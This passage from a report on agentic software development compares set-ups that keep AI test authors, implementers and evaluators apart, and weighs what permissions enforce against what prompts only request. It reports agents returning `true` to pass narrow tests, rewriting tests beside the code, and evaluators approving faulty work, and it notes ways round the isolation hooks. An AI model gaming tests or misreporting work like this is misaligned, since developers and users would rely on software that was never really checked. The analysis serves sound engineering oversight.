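The extra tokens seem to come from working in small steps. In two further runs on the medium task, agents wrote all the tests at once before writing the code. These runs averaged about 444,000 tokens, fewer than the runs without TDD, and ranked second and fifth of six. Token counts also overstate the cost, because they include text that the model rereads cheaply at every turn.

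One agent wrote the tests and the code in the same session, so this experiment doesn't show whether a separate test author helps. It also had too few runs to rule out a modest benefit from writing tests first, as did the earlier trial of test-first instructions on real software issues. Böckeler measures her agents' tests with mutants instead of telling the agents to write tests first, and she has begun trying test scenarios that a person approves and freezes.

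### A test author that starts fresh

The consultancy 8th Light gives the tests to a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts with its own context and tools. Haldeman (2026), in *Teaching the Agent Our Craft*, describes how two developers used this with Claude Code to build a platform for patients with chronic pain:

1. The main agent reads the task, explores the code and proposes a series of small cycles. Each has a description of the required behaviour and a reason why its test should fail at first.
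2. A developer approves the plan.
3. For each cycle, the main agent sends the description to the test-writing subagent, which has not seen the main agent's conversation.
4. The subagent writes the tests, runs them and confirms that they fail for the stated reason.
5. The main agent writes the least code that makes them pass.

The subagent cannot copy the code for its own cycle, because that code doesn't exist yet. A hook, a script that Claude Code runs at set points, also stops the subagent from using its editing tools outside the test folders.

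The separation is loose. The subagent can still search and read the rest of the project, including code from earlier cycles. It can also change any file through shell commands, which the hook doesn't check. The hook doesn't apply to the main agent, so the implementer can rewrite a failing test.

The main agent's interpretation of the task can also reach the subagent through the description, and the main safeguard against this is the developer who approves the plan. The red step adds little protection, since the tests in Haldeman's example fail only because a web address does not exist yet.

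Haldeman says the whole set-up let two people take on work that would normally need a larger team, but gives no fault count or comparison. Engineers still adjusted how some tests were written.

### Scenarios outside the repository

StrongDM, which makes access-management software, went further by no longer having people write or review code. McCarthy (2026) writes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that its agents soon began taking shortcuts, such as returning `true` to pass a narrow test. An agent could also rewrite a test stored next to the code. His three-person team therefore turned to scenarios, which describe how a user would complete a task from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase.

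A language model judges the results. The team measures what it calls satisfaction, the share of observed runs across all the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. The agents built working copies of services such as Slack and Jira so that the team could run thousands of scenarios an hour. According to Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, the team checked these copies for compatibility with widely used client libraries for the real services. This check doesn't depend on the agents' understanding of the services, because a copy that doesn't behave like Slack should fail with a library written for Slack.

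The satisfaction score has no such outside check. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the judge may share the blind spots of the agents that wrote the code, however varied the scenarios are. McCarthy doesn't report how often the judge was right, how many faults reached users, or what happened without the scenarios. Willison visited the team in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations, which confirms that the system existed but not that its software was reliable.

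Other developers have built the same idea into tools. The documentation for *scenario* describes a folder named `.agents/holdout/` for scenarios that implementers are not supposed to see, though a separate folder does not by itself stop an agent from opening them. Sigil's *Dark Factory* describes a stricter rule, under which the component that writes feedback for the implementer can read the names of the hidden scenarios and whether each passed, but not their contents. Sigil makes the tool, so this is its own account of how well the isolation works.

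### What the model developers recommend

Anthropic and OpenAI both cautiously suggest using separate sessions. Anthropic's best-practice guide for Claude Code mentions having one Claude write tests and another write code to pass them. It recommends reviewing code in a fresh session so that Claude isn't biased towards code it has just written. OpenAI's *Building an AI-Native Engineering Team* says that generating tests in a separate session "can be helpful". It also tells teams to confirm that new tests fail before they start work on the feature, and makes engineers responsible for checking that the model did not take shortcuts or leave tests empty. Neither company gives measurements to support using separate sessions.

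*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product built without relying on a separate test author. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote every line, including the tests. Lopopolo estimates that this took about a tenth of the time writing it by hand would have taken.

The most detailed account of a separate checker is a 2026 post on Anthropic's engineering blog about harness design for long-running applications. The setup used three Claude agents. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, a generator built the application, and an evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed on what the finished work had to do. This makes the checks concrete before the code for that stage is written, but it also means both agents share one interpretation of the requirements.

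The evaluator was a poor tester at first. It found real faults but talked itself into approving the work anyway, and it rarely tried unusual cases. The engineer had to read its logs and revise its instructions several times, but still found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

In one comparison, the agents had to build a program for making video games. The single agent's game ignored the player's input, while the team's game was playable. According to Nextpoint's summary, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, and the team took six hours and cost $200. The comparison does not isolate the evaluator's effect, because each setup was run only once and the planner had also expanded the request into 16 features.

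With a newer model, the engineer cut the evaluator back to checks at the end of the build. The evaluator had become unnecessary overhead for tasks that the generator now handled reliably. On a harder task, building a music program, it still caught a record button that switched on but recorded no sound. This fits the earlier probability model, in which a second agent has fewer errors to catch as the implementer's error rate falls.

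### What permissions enforce and what prompts only request

These reports use "isolated" for very different arrangements, some advisory and some enforced. Anthropic's guide makes the same distinction within Claude Code, where project instructions are advisory but hooks run every time.

| Set-up | What tools or permissions enforce | What depends on instructions or convention |
|---|---|---|
| Willison's red/green TDD | Nothing | Writing tests first and watching them fail |
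| thoughtbot's reviewed tests | Nothing | The agent waiting for a person to approve the tests |
| Haldeman's subagent | The test author's editing tools work only on test files | The test author ignoring existing code, and the implementer leaving the tests alone |
| Hacker News, three subagents | Nothing | The test author not reading the code, and the implementer not reading the tests |
| Hacker News, read-only tests | The implementer cannot change the tests | The implementer not writing special cases for them |
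| McCarthy's scenarios | Often separate storage, with no access controls described | The implementer not finding or reading the scenarios |
| Sigil's scenarios | The feedback component cannot read the scenarios | The scenarios describing the right behaviour |

The Hacker News user with three subagents assigned one to write tests from the specification, one to write code from the specification and the pass or fail results, and one to tidy the code. When others asked how the user restricted what each agent could see, the user offered a script but admitted to not using it, because the user had checked the logs and never found an agent peeking at files it wasn't meant to see. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is one person's reading of their own logs, and agents in the experiments often exploited tests they could see. Another user in the thread suggested starting a new container for each prompt,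 which would enforce the separation if the container held only the permitted files.

The user with three subagents acknowledged that separating the agents does not protect against a vague specification. The coordinating agent was supposed to watch for tests that passed too easily and to question the specification, but the user did not consider this a complete defence.

### Costs that users report

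Poor tests are the most common complaint. One Hacker News user saw Claude and Codex praise each other's test coverage, then found tests that only confirmed that the test set-up had loaded. Another asked how to keep a test author that is rewarded for writing failing tests from writing subtly broken ones, but nobody in the thread answered.

Anthropic's guide warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. Developers who act on every report end up with needless code and tests for cases that can't happen. The guide advises having reviewers report only gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

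Loops can also stall. Claude Code users can set a hook that stops an agent from finishing until its checks pass. After eight blocks in a row, Claude Code overrides the hook and ends the turn. This prevents an endless loop over a wrong test, but it also lets the agent finish while a correct test is still failing.

Spending varies widely. McCarthy considers $1,000 a day in tokens per engineer the minimum for a well-developed system, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month. Willison himself manages with a $200 monthly subscription, and a Hacker News user whose team reviews code in a separate Claude session reports spending about the same per developer. Böckeler also points to the work of maintaining the instructions, since she needed several attempts to make Sonnet follow TDD and expects to need more when the model changes.

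Using a cheaper model as the implementer can cost more overall. Insight (2026), an IT services firm, found that one of its cheapest models produced one of its most expensive features, because weaker code needed more rounds of paid review. When the team separately ran a fixed set of 38 unit tests, it found that the review step had approved code that passed as few as 12 of them. Insight warns that most of the striking early results disappeared in a second, more careful run.
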